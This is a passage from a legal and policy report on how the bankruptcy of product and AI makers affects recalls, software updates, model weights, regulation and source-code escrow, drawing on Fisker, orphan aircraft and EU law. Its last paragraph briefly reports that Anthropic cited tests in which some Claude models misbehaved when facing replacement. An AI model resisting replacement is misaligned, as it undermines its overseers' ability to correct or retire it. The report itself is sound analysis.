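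American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to Uber and Lyft drivers, offered $46.25 million for Fisker's remaining 3,321 Oceans, or about $13,900 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manhattan Beach EV maker Fisker went bankrupt*. Fisker would not honor warranties on the cars or owe any repairs or updates, autoevolution reported. The court approved the sale in July.

Existing Ocean owners had no part in that contract. More than 3,000 of them had formed the Fisker Owners Association and hired a lawyer. InsideEVs reported that a proposed sale order required Fisker to take "commercially reasonable steps" to provide owners with updates and parts and to fix recalled cars. The association's lawyer still had "grave concerns" about all three.

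The court also gave Fisker access to $750,000 to rehire staff who issued software updates and to continue work on the recalls. Fisker's largest secured creditor wanted to move the case to chapter 7, but Fisker replied that it would then lose the people looking after more than 4,000 American customers. The choice of bankruptcy chapter can therefore determine whether any engineers remain to write a fix.

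Keeping the engineers did not guarantee that they would work on customers' cars. Ed Rios, Fisker's former service director, recalls in Electrify News' *The Real Cost of Fisker's Bankruptcy* that the chief restructuring officer told staff to stop that work and prepare the cars for American Lease. Rios hoped to run a repair business for Ocean owners, so he is not a neutral witness, but the order he describes would have made financial sense because American Lease was paying the estate and the owners were not.

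#### Who paid for the recalls

By October 2024 the Fisker Ocean was subject to five American recalls. Three needed only software updates, according to *Fisker Ocean Recall Costs Will Be Covered By The Automaker, Judge Rules* (Dnistran, 2024). The other two needed new parts to fix door handles that could fail and a water pump whose failure could cut power to the wheels. In September, Fisker announced that it would supply the parts but owners would pay for the labor. A few days later it offered to cover both, then withdrew that offer.

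Under Fisker's plan, owners might have got their money back if the company recovered enough from its suppliers, according to Carscoops' *Fisker Wants Owners To Pay Recall Labor, DOJ Says No Way*. A short post, *Fisker's recall funding plan challenged by NHTSA in bankruptcy court*, reports that the plan also capped recall spending at $750,000. That is about $99 for each of the 7,545 US cars in the water pump recall alone.

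The Justice Department objected on behalf of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), arguing that the law on recalls "makes no distinction between parts and labor" and that NHTSA might have a priority claim against the estate. On October 11, the court approved a revised plan under which the estate paid for both parts and labor. Fisker's *Combined Disclosure Statement and Chapter 11 Plan of Liquidation* (2024) lists claims by NHTSA and by owners seeking reimbursement separately from the classes of ordinary creditors, alongside taxes and the costs of the bankruptcy.

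The objection shows that a recall rule can change how an insolvent company spends its money, at least when the government goes to court to enforce it. However, Fisker conceded before any judge had to rule on the scope of section 30120A, so the case sets little precedent.

#### The servers

No comparable rule protected the cars' connection to the cloud. In early October, after paying tens of millions of dollars, American Lease learned that Fisker could not move the cars' data to a server Fisker did not own. According to Dnistran's *Fisker Ocean Vehicle Data 'Impossible' To Port To Another Server* (2024), the cars would probably still drive without the connection, but they would lose software updates, remote diagnosis and the phone app. American Lease filed an emergency objection and asked the court to reject the whole plan.

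The two sides settled minutes before the hearing on October 11. Bloomberg Law's *Fisker Gets Bankruptcy Plan Approved After Last-Minute Deal* (2024) reports that American Lease agreed to pay the estate $500,000 a year for five years to keep Fisker's cloud online. Other owners were to benefit too, because American Lease had 3,000 of the same cars and happened to need the same servers.

According to Electrek, American Lease had agreed to extend the service to private owners, but nobody signed the agreement. American Lease later asked the owners' association to pay 58% of all operating costs. The association wanted itemized invoices, American Lease refused, and owners lost their remote connection. The dispute also blocked a pending software recall, Electrek reported. By then, according to Legal Era, the cars had gone to American Lease and the intellectual property to creditors.

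#### The recalls since 2024

On paper, the software recalls reached every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) shows that all 6,864 cars in a recall for loss of power had the fix by the autumn of 2025, up from 2,893 a year earlier. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026) shows that all 7,745 cars in a recall for a braking fault had the fix by the end of 2025.

These figures, which manufacturers submit themselves, look too good. Neither report lists any cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, although the owners' association says insurers have written off Oceans after minor accidents. Electrify News reports that a fifth of Oceans needed a technician to complete the remote update. The blocked recall reported by Electrek is also hard to reconcile with a 100% success rate, unless it concerned a later update.

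Recalls that needed a mechanic went worse. *Water pump failure can cause loss of drive power*, a page of federal recall data from May 2026, lists that recall as 59.96% complete, which leaves about 3,000 cars unrepaired. Fisker gave owners of 2023 cars until June 30, 2026 to enroll for recall repairs and reimbursement. Recall repairs normally have no such early deadline, and it is unclear who would now pay for repairs if an owner missed it.

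Fisker and NHTSA agreed on a sixth recall in late October 2024, after the plan was approved. Drivers had complained that cars sometimes would not shift into park or moved the wrong way, and Fisker knew of one injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-865* (2025), which Fisker filed the following March, lists as the remedy a software update that Fisker had first released in March 2024, before the bankruptcy. The person who completed the form wrote "I am entering dummy dates to satisfy the system". The estate could still do the paperwork and distribute an existing fix, but the episode doesn't show that it could have written a new one.

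The Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026), updated in September, says enthusiasts can keep the car running. Two suppliers sell parts, independent technicians do repairs, and the association, which charges members $400 a year, provides some software updates. The guide also warns that there is no warranty, that some cars have failed beyond repair, and that a weak battery can stop the original door handles from working and trap people inside.

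Other companies are adding new functions to the cars. *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Comma AI now offers a hands-free driving system that works with the Ocean and more than 300 other models. If the system interacts badly with the Ocean's own software, Comma AI can change its product but cannot ask Fisker's engineers to change Fisker's software.

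### Selling a model out of the estate

The most valuable property in an AI developer's estate could be a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Lawyers who wrote in 2026 about selling such assets were mostly concerned with whether the company owned what it wanted to sell. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, published that February by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, examines companies that have adapted a model licensed from another firm and companies that only pay for access to a model on another firm's servers. It points out that bankruptcy doesn't enlarge a company's rights, so an estate may have much less to sell than its creditors expect. The paper deliberately leaves out companies that build and run their own models, the case in which a developer's exit would take away the most.

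Licenses can also obstruct a rescue. Many courts hold that the holder of a nonexclusive license can't transfer it without the owner's consent. Morgan Lewis explains that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company also needs consent to keep such a license. In the First and Fifth Circuits, it doesn't if it has no plan to transfer the license. In four others, including the Third, which covers Delaware, it may need consent even if it plans to continue the business itself. If the robots' vision software depends on another firm's model, that firm could therefore decide whether anyone may lawfully keep running the fleet.

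An estate may be able to sell a failed company's records as well as its weights. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, an undated article from another law firm, describes a market for internal messages, code repositories and problem reports as training data for other companies' models. A later engineer could use the same records to learn why the robots brake as they do. The article warns that the records may contain personal data, trade secrets and confidential legal advice, and recommends a careful review before any sale. That review costs money, so an estate in a hurry may prefer to sell nothing and let the files disappear. Selling a copy for training would not help deployers unless someone also kept a copy for them.

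None of the three articles discusses who would patch or monitor the systems that the seller's customers already use. The closest discussion is Spencer Fane's on copyright, where a free-and-clear order can protect a buyer from claims over what the bankrupt company did, but not from claims over the buyer's own later use of the model. The same reasoning should apply to safety. A buyer that puts the robots' driving model into warehouse machines would be responsible for accidents in the warehouse, but would ordinarily owe nothing to a deployer still using the old robots on the pavement.

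A buyer can agree to take on more. When a new company bought most of Chrysler's business in 2009, it accepted responsibility for recalls of cars the old Chrysler had built, according to a filing by FCA US, as the new company was later named. The new company planned to sell cars under the same brand and needed drivers to trust it. A buyer who wants only a model's weights has no such motive. If a warehouse company offers $2 million for the weights and a robot operator offers $1.5 million and a promise to maintain the fleet, the creditors will prefer the $2 million unless a regulator can make the estate pay for the fleet's safety.

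General Motors also sold most of its business to a new company in 2009, and its case shows a limit to the protection that buyers get. The court's order shielded the new company from most claims about older cars. In 2014, the new company recalled cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the order could not block certain claims by those cars' owners, because the old company had known enough about the defect to warn them and had not notified them directly of the sale. An AI developer without a list of its deployers can't notify them directly, so anyone who buys its assets has a selfish reason to ask for one.

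## What current law requires of a maker that closes

A bankruptcy court can hold a failing developer to a safety rule only if lawmakers have already written one. Most European product laws require a maker that closes to warn people and leave its records behind, but let customers keep using the product. Aviation law is stricter. An aircraft may normally fly only while some company is responsible for its design, so it loses its normal permission to fly when that company ceases to exist.

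### Duties to warn people and keep records

Four European Union laws matter most here. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of connected hardware and software. The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The medical device rules cover interrupted supply, and a new directive on product liability sets out who must compensate people injured by a defective product. The table uses the AI Act dates set by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

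| Law | Duty | Applies from | Who performs it once the maker has dissolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Fix security flaws during the support period | December 11, 2027 | Nobody |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Announce the closure | December 11, 2027 | Importers and distributors that learn of it |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Keep technical documents for ten years | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Depends on each country's rules |
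| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor the system in use | In practice, the same dates | Nobody |
| Medical device rules | Warn of interrupted supply | January 10, 2025 | Nobody, so the warning has to come earlier |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate injured people | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Sometimes an importer or the maker of a component |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

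The act applies to products that a company supplies commercially, and to any remote service that the maker designed and the product needs in order to work. If the robot company sold its robots to delivery firms, the act would cover the control servers too. If it kept the robots and sold only deliveries, it might never have supplied a product and could fall outside the act. A model that customers reach only through a web browser generally falls outside it too. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own laws.

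The maker must deal with security flaws throughout the support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. FTC staff could not find this information for most of the products they checked. The European Commission can also set minimum periods for particular types of product if the periods makers choose look inadequate, which should discourage makers from promising too little.

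Suppose the robot company sells its robots in January 2028 with support until January 2033, and closes in June 2030. For the remaining 31 months, nobody has to write patches, because only the manufacturer has that duty. The act also requires each security update to stay available for at least ten years, so deployers should be able to download an update released in May 2030 until at least May 2040. But if the company stored its updates in the cloud and nobody pays for the hosting, they will probably disappear within months.

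Under Article 13(23), a maker that is ceasing operations and therefore can't comply with the act must tell the authorities before it stops, and must also tell users "by any means available and to the extent possible". The article sets no minimum notice, so the few days that Embodied gave Moxie's owners would probably have been enough. In a liquidation, the official in charge could send the notice at little cost. A fine for not sending it would be a weak deterrent, since it would mostly reduce what the other creditors receive.

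If the maker tells no one, an importer or distributor that learns of the closure must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, the users. This is probably the act's most useful provision for orphaned systems, because importers and distributors are usually still in business and may know who bought the product. However, they don't have to check whether their suppliers still exist. Importers are involved only when a product comes from outside the EU, so customers of a European maker depend on its distributors, and those who bought directly from the maker may not be told.

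Importers and distributors have further duties when something breaks the rules. Under Article 19(5), an importer must take corrective measures if the product doesn't conform. Under Article 20(4), a distributor must make sure somebody does so if either the product or the maker's processes don't conform. A dissolved company has no process for fixing flaws, so Article 20(4), read literally, could oblige a shop to make sure somebody fixes, withdraws or recalls the product. A shop can't write firmware, which leaves withdrawal or recall. However, a court may well decide that lawmakers never meant to put the cost of a maker's failure on every shop that sold its products.

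The maker can't solve the problem through its authorized representative, a person or firm it may appoint to deal with regulators. The representative can keep the technical documents for ten years or more and answer the authorities' questions, but the act excludes handling security flaws from the representative's mandate. The maker could hire a contractor to write patches, but the contractor would owe the work only to the maker and would presumably stop when the maker stopped paying.

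The procedures for reporting flaws also depend on the manufacturer still existing. If a researcher reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the robots, the national computer security team must inform the manufacturer. After consulting the manufacturer, the team can warn the public if that would help prevent or contain a severe incident. If there is no manufacturer to consult, the team can presumably still warn the public, but it can't issue a fix. Under a non-binding recital, makers should consider releasing their source code when support ends.

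In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed that the act's reporting duties would apply from September 11, 2026, and most of the act from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them later.

### The AI Act

Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the provider or its representative goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before then, the country where it is established must determine how the documents remain available. A country could, for instance, make liquidators deposit the files with a regulator or make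 providers pay for storage in advance.

The files describe the system's design, data, testing and human oversight, so a regulator could learn which patients the developer had tested the hospital's image-reading model on. They don't have to include the model's weights or signing keys, so an engineer could use them to understand the model but not to rebuild it. Article 18 gives the hospital no right to see the files.

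Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. It has no clause about bankruptcy, and nobody has to take over the monitoring if the provider closes while the system is still in use. The Digital Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The guidance could advise providers to plan for closure, though Article 72 doesn't require them to.

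#### Products with their own laws

The omnibus also removed machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, from the products to which the AI Act's main requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. It must carry over provisions including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but it need not carry over Article 18. Machinery law already requires makers to keep technical documentation for ten years. But while the AI Act requires countries to decide what happens to the files of a bankrupt maker of hiring software, it will not require this for robots. The omission may be an oversight, since storing the files would cost little.

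For medical devices and some other products, the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to identify where existing law protects people at least as well as the AI Act. It may then limit several of the Act's articles, including Article 18. Hospitals would lose little, because medical device law has its own rule on bankrupt makers' files.

#### Systems already in use

A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the AI Act only if its design later changes significantly. That may never happen to an orphaned system, because no developer is left to change it. If the developer of a hiring tool closes in early 2027, the tool could stay outside the Act for as long as anyone uses it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030. If the provider has dissolved by then, a public body would presumably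 have to meet the deployer's duties alone or replace the system.

The Commission's AI Office supervises many AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Under a new power, it can order those providers to retain data and documents it needs to check compliance. An order in the weeks before a developer closes could stop staff from deleting logs, though somebody would still have to pay to store them.

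### Warning hospitals before supply stops

Since January 2025, EU law has required a maker of medical devices to give warning if it expects to interrupt or stop supply and could reasonably foresee serious harm to patients as a result. It must tell its national authority and the hospitals, doctors and dealers it supplies directly at least six months in advance, except in exceptional circumstances. Dealers must then pass the warning on to the firms and hospitals they supply.

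Six months' notice gives a hospital enough time to choose and test another image-reading model. But a company that loses its funding overnight can't give that notice, and would presumably claim exceptional circumstances. The rule also concerns the supply of devices, and it is less clear whether it covers a maker that has already delivered its software and stops updating it.

Notice also achieves little without money to fund continued support. Second Sight wrote to Argus II users eight months before it ran out of cash. A warning sent to European authorities and hospitals on the same day would have met this deadline, but users would still have lost their support.

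Medical device law also requires countries to ensure that a bankrupt maker's documents stay available to the authorities for at least 10 years after it sold the last device, or 15 years for implants. The files might well have shown whether an MRI scan was safe for Ross Doerr, but his doctor would have had to persuade an official to look at them.

### Compensation when the maker no longer exists

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, for injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so a council can't use it to recover the cost of clearing robots from its pavements.

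The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer can be liable if a lack of updates makes its product unsafe. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer. For example, a robot whose California manufacturer has closed might hit a pedestrian in Lyon because nobody patched its braking software. The importer could normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the robot went on the market, but it can't use this defense if the defect is a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control.

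The directive defines that control partly as the ability to supply updates, which a dissolved company no longer has. Read literally, this would give the importer its defense back when the manufacturer disappears and the pedestrian most needs someone else to sue. The pedestrian could reply that the software was faulty from the start and that a patch would only have removed the fault. That is true of many faults, but the argument may not help if the robot became dangerous because the streets around it had changed.

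If the robot's maker was French, there is no importer to sue. The supplier of its vision model would be liable if the model was defective and caused the accident. A distributor can usually avoid liability by naming, within a month, either its own supplier or a responsible company in the EU, and the named company probably doesn't have to be solvent still. People hurt by a European product whose maker has closed may therefore be worse off than those hurt by an imported one.

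If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the directive allows countries to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money. Countries don't have to create such schemes, so whether the pedestrian receives anything may depend on where the accident happened.

### Aircraft that lose their design holder

A *type certificate* is the official approval of an aircraft's design. In Europe, the company that holds it must analyze fault reports from the whole fleet, develop fixes for unsafe designs, and keep the design records and maintenance instructions up to date. For AI systems, the corresponding tasks are monitoring, providing updates, and maintaining records and know-how.

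According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, an aircraft's type certificate automatically becomes invalid if its holder ceases to exist, because nobody is left to meet the holder's responsibilities. The type certificate also becomes invalid if the holder surrenders it or stops meeting those responsibilities, so an aircraft can become an *orphan* while its maker is still in business. An orphan aircraft can't have a normal certificate of airworthiness, even if its owner maintains it well.

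EASA used to relax this rule by issuing *specific airworthiness specifications*, which approved an orphan aircraft's design and allowed the aircraft to fly on a restricted certificate. The EU's 2018 aviation regulation no longer recognizes them as a design approval. EASA's *Specific Airworthiness Specifications* explains that the agency therefore stopped issuing them, but that those issued by September 2018 remain valid, along with the restricted certificates based on them.

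EASA's guidance on newer orphans is inconsistent. According to an FAQ answer last updated in January 2024, aircraft that became orphans before July 24, 2018 may keep flying if they have the old specifications and a restricted certificate, but future orphans "will no longer be allowed to be operated". According to EASA's page on the specifications, however, an orphan may fly on either a restricted certificate or a *permit to fly* if EASA has approved its design.

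A permit to fly is more limited and can cover noncommercial flying in simple aircraft. If the more lenient page is right, the owner of a newly orphaned two-seater might still be able to fly it for pleasure, but a business would have to replace it.

Permits have helped some owners of older orphan aircraft. Flyer's *EASA reconsiders policy on 'orphan' aircraft* reports that EASA agreed to let aircraft with restricted certificates, including the Beagle Pup and the Gardan Horizon, move to permits if their owners wished. In Britain, which still followed EASA's rules at the time, inspectors from the Light Aircraft Association could carry out the annual checks, and owners who joined could use its engineering services. The association, which already had more than 2,700 aircraft in its fleet, could thus supply much of the expertise that owners had lost, although EASA still had to approve modifications.

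#### The complaint about safe aircraft

Owners can fairly complain that the rule may ground safe aircraft. An airworthy aircraft is no more dangerous the day after a company dissolves. If the design is simple and has flown for 50 years, mechanics probably know its weaknesses well. The owner did nothing wrong and may have been unable to keep the company in business.

The argument for the rule is that dangerous flaws can appear later. If a mechanic finds a crack in an aircraft's wing, someone has to work out whether other aircraft of that type have it too and design a repair. Without a certificate holder, no company has that duty. This is a strong reason to ground a new, complicated airliner, but a weaker one to ground a Gardan Horizon that an experienced association inspects every year. Most AI systems are more like the airliner, because they are new and attackers keep looking for flaws in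 them.

Grounding is also unusually safe because a parked aircraft harms nobody, whereas ending permission to use an adaptive brain stimulator could injure the patient. Even for delivery robots, the rule would work only if somebody was there to obey it, as a pilot with a lapsed certificate can. An unattended robot will keep driving unless its software checks for a valid permit.

The European rule gives owners a strong reason to find a new certificate holder before the old one dissolves. It may also make the certificate worth something to the estate, since every owner of that type of aircraft needs somebody to hold it. But a new holder could charge those owners heavily for support.

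Under American law, a type certificate doesn't end automatically when the aircraft's maker closes. It remains in effect until the holder surrenders it or the Federal Aviation Administration suspends or revokes it. The agency can also release some old design data to people who maintain orphaned aircraft. American owners are therefore less likely to lose the use of their aircraft because of a company's paperwork, but they may fly for years with no one responsible for the design.

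### Britain's authorized self-driving entity

Before a car may legally drive itself in Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to authorize it and a company to take responsibility for how it drives. This *authorized self-driving entity* will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and it must be of good repute and good financial standing.

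The financial test goes back to a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. They wanted the company to show that it had enough money to respond to regulators and organize a recall. Fisker's attempt to cap its recall spending illustrates the risk that a company will not fully fund a recall.

A company may have the money when the government authorizes its cars but not later, as the sudden closure of the robot maker Anki shows. A regulator would have to repeat the financial test often or make the company set the money aside where it can't spend it. The Act leaves these details to regulations, and the government issued a call for evidence on those regulations in December 2025.

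If the company fails, the car keeps its authorization unless the government suspends or withdraws it, whereas an aircraft loses its type certificate automatically. The government can therefore consider the consequences before it acts. These may be fairly mild for a car with a steering wheel, because the owner can still drive it, but the owner does lose the self-driving feature and the legal protection from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

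A taxi without a driver's seat would have to stop carrying passengers. Such services also need a licensed operator to oversee the vehicles, so if the software developer closed, a separate operator could at least bring them back to a depot. This would not help if one company did both jobs, as the hypothetical robot company does. The Act is also meant for road vehicles, so it would be little help to a council with robots on its pavements whose maker has closed.

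### Laws on the most capable models

Recent laws on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, focus on what developers do while they are in business. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. It has no provisions on a developer's bankruptcy, dissolution or withdrawal from the market.

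SB 53's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer whose sales collapse could therefore no longer have those duties while people are still using its models, even though it has become more likely to abandon those models.

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, anyone who acquired all the rights in a frontier model also took on the developer's duties. Such duties tend to stay with the seller in ordinary asset sales, a gap this rule would have closed. The bill had no provision for a developer that closes without a buyer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

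The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily, has no rule on insolvency either. Signatories promise to keep documentation on their models for ten years. For models that pose the greatest risks, they also promise to protect the weights from theft until they delete or publish them. The security promise doesn't expire when the developer stops selling the model, so it is unusually relevant to a closure. But a liquidator may have no security staff to keep it, and a buyer of the weights might not have signed the code.

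A formal standard could eventually deal with a developer's closure, but the European Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

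## Holding code, model weights and know-how in escrow

The files that EU law preserves when a developer goes bankrupt aren't enough for a deployer to maintain the AI system. A deployer that wants more has to arrange it by contract while the developer is still in business. The usual arrangement is *escrow*, in which the developer deposits code or other material with a third party, who gives it to the deployer when stated conditions are met.

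### From deposit to release

Software companies usually give customers only object code, which a computer can run but a programmer can't easily change. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (Raymond, 2007) compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to the recipe. If the chef dies, a customer who has the recipe can hire another chef.

Suppose a delivery firm buys robots from the robot company and wants access to the recipe. Baldia, in *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a practice note for lawyers, describes the usual procedure. For the robots, it would go like this:

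1. The delivery firm, the robot company and an escrow agent sign an agreement alongside the main contract.
2. The robot company deposits its source code, build scripts, documentation and third-party software. A reasonably skilled outsider should be able to run, maintain and modify the software from the deposit alone. The company adds a new deposit with each release.
3. The agent, or someone better equipped, verifies that the deposit is complete and accurate. The company gets time to correct any gaps.
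4. If the delivery firm believes that a *release condition* has occurred, it writes to the agent. Common conditions are insolvency, the end of support, a serious breach of the support contract, and the layoff of many of the staff who maintain the software.
5. The agent tells the robot company, usually within five business days. The company then usually has 30 days to object.
6. If the company doesn't object, the agent hands over the deposit. If it does, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.
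7. The delivery firm may repair and adapt the software for its own business. The robot company still owns it.

For hosted services, Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner SaaS Escrow Considerations Part 2* (2017) suggests adding long outages to the release conditions, using the uptime promised in the contract as a guide to how long an outage must last to trigger release.

If no one objects, release takes about 37 days from the delivery firm's letter. That is too slow for the robots in the earlier invented example, which had a 30-day limit on running unattended. Baldia advises customers to negotiate shorter periods for critical software and to consider asking for immediate access if the developer files for bankruptcy. A dissolved company can't object to a release, but a bankruptcy trustee can, and might do so because the code will sell for more if fewer people have it.

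An escrow can also lapse because of unpaid fees. If they stay unpaid for 30 days after a warning, the agent can usually end the agreement, and it then returns the deposit to the developer. If the robot company was paying, its code could be back in the estate before the delivery firm hears of any trouble. The delivery firm would be safer paying the fees itself.

### The right to keep using the software

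A customer gains little from a copy of the code if it has lost the right to use it. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology license it had granted to Lubrizol. Lubrizol lost the right to use the technology and kept only a claim for damages. The court conceded that customers might be reluctant to deal with companies in financial difficulty as a result. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

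When a trustee rejects a license, section 365(n) lets the customer either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the software as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing. Those rights last for the rest of the contract and any extension the customer is entitled to. A customer that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties and can't deduct what the developer owes it. In return, the trustee must hand over any material promised in the contract and may not stop the customer from getting it from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

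The hospital could therefore keep its image-reading model, but it couldn't make the estate maintain it. Finnegan, a law firm, lists maintenance, support and new developments among the duties that end. If the hospital pays a single annual fee for both license and support, it might have to keep paying the full fee for the license alone, so it should ask for separate prices at the start.

The protection also covers only what existed on the day of the filing. According to a Senate report that Raymond quotes, the customer must have agreed on access beforehand and the material must already have physically existed. If an engineer finishes a patch a week after the filing, the hospital presumably has no right to it.

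Customers also need to word the release condition carefully. Another part of section 365 generally invalidates contract terms that change a party's rights solely because the other party is insolvent or bankrupt. Baldia still lists bankruptcy among the common release conditions, and an American Bar Association committee included it in a model agreement in 1992. Raymond, who used to work for an escrow supplier, found no clear ruling on whether such a condition works and recommends relying on other events, such as the trustee's rejection of the license or a failure to maintain the software. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, purchasing guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, suggests the end of business operations as one release condition. It also advises buyers to describe the escrow agreement as "supplementary to" the license, the statute's wording.

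Customers of hosted services get much less from section 365(n), because it protects licenses of intellectual property. LegalSifter's *Don't Use License Agreements For Software-As-a-Service* explains that a customer that only logs in to someone else's computer makes no copy of the software and so needs no copyright license. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a license to secret model weights probably qualifies for protection, but a contract for access may not. The weights qualify only if the developer took reasonable steps to keep them secret, which may be hard to show once it has laid off its security staff.

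JD Supra's *Some Legal Issues to Consider When Migrating to Become a Service Provider* warns companies that if they call access a "license", they could conceivably have to keep providing it in bankruptcy. That seems unlikely, since the section gives customers no right to make the estate perform the contract, and running a server is performance. The delivery firm could keep using the software on its robots but couldn't make the estate keep the control room open.

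### How often deposits fail

Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76% of the deposits sent to the company for analysis were incomplete. The company found no build or configuration instructions in 38% of the deposits it verified, and it needed more input from the developer to compile 92% of those it examined.

These undated figures come from a company that was selling verification. NCC Group later bought the business. In the six months to September 2025, verification brought in £12.2 million, or about 37%, of the £33.2 million in revenue at the group's escrow arm, Escode, according to its *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*. The sample is also unusual, because most customers who pay for an analysis presumably have complicated or important software. An "incomplete" deposit might lack only one minor file.

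The 92% figure matters most when the developer has closed, because a customer who opens an untested deposit can no longer ask the developer for what is missing, as Iron Mountain could. If the figure held for AI systems, that customer would have about an 8% chance of compiling the code without help.

*A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, by Weigl, Binder and colleagues, supports the general worry but not Iron Mountain's percentages. They are mostly academics, though one worked for a software-quality company. They write that escrow agents often check deposits for little more than viruses, and that a thorough manual review is expensive. Their program rebuilds the software from the deposit and compares the result with the customer's copy. They demonstrated it on one open-source project, so their results can't show how often real deposits fail.

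Iron Mountain offered four tests of a deposit: listing the contents, compiling the code, comparing the result with the customer's version, and checking that the rebuilt software worked. For the robots, the last test should go further. The deposit should pass only if a team that has never worked for the robot company can use it, without the company's help, to build an update, install it on one robot, read that robot's alerts and bring it to a safe state.

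### What an AI deposit has to hold

Several escrow companies now offer escrow for AI systems. Escode's *What is software escrow* defines AI escrow as securing the weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (the settings used in training) needed to rebuild a system. Ryan and Sweet (2024), who work for the escrow company SES Secure, say in *Software Escrow* that a deposit needs both the code and the data behind the model. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* advertises daily copies of models, agents, prompts and workflows, and a map of the servers and data services they depend on.

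These lists concentrate on getting the service running again, but keeping it safe takes more. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), organizations that run downloadable models take on access control, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and the handling of security flaws, among other tasks. The table shows what would happen to the delivery robots if a new operator received everything except one item.

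| Missing item | Function it defeats | What happens to the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Updates | Engineers can't retrain the driving model when it misreads a new kind of crossing |
| Serving code, which runs the model and connects it to the robot | Updates | A corrected model has nothing to run on |
| Safety filters | Ability to stop | Robots no longer slow down or halt by themselves when the model chooses a dangerous move |
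| Evaluation sets, the test cases for each release | Updates | Nobody can tell whether a fix for one fault makes braking worse |
| Incident logs | Monitoring | Staff can't tell a new fault from one that has happened eleven times before |
| Signing keys | Updates | Robots reject every fix |
| Cloud accounts and domain names | Monitoring and ability to stop | Robots send alerts to, and take commands from, an address the operator doesn't control |
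| Third-party licenses | Updates | The supplier of the vision model can forbid the operator to use or change it |
| Staff knowledge | Records and know-how | Nobody knows why the robots ignore one of their sensors in the rain |

Without the signing key, the operator would have to visit 2,000 robots and replace their software by hand, if the hardware allows that. Safety filters, such as Moxie's KidFilter, are easy to forget because a system can seem to work without them.

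A developer may be unable to deposit parts of its product that it doesn't own. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker belongs to another company. The word processor's maker may not have the spell checker's source code, or may have no right to deposit it. A similar problem can arise under an arrangement that Chafetz and colleagues describe, in which an AI developer owns only its adjustments to another firm's closed model. The delivery firm could ask the supplier of the vision model for a direct promise to license the model to whoever takes over the robots. It has to get that promise before the exit, while the supplier still hopes to sell more licenses.

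Staff knowledge is the hardest item to deposit. The robot company could record its engineers explaining past design decisions, and keep a current list of people willing to work for a successor at an agreed daily rate. Neither measure would fully replace the engineers, but the test with an outside team would at least show what they had forgotten to write down.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

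A developer can also preserve the weights itself. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic wanted to be able to make old models available again. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research, the possibility that the models themselves have interests, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

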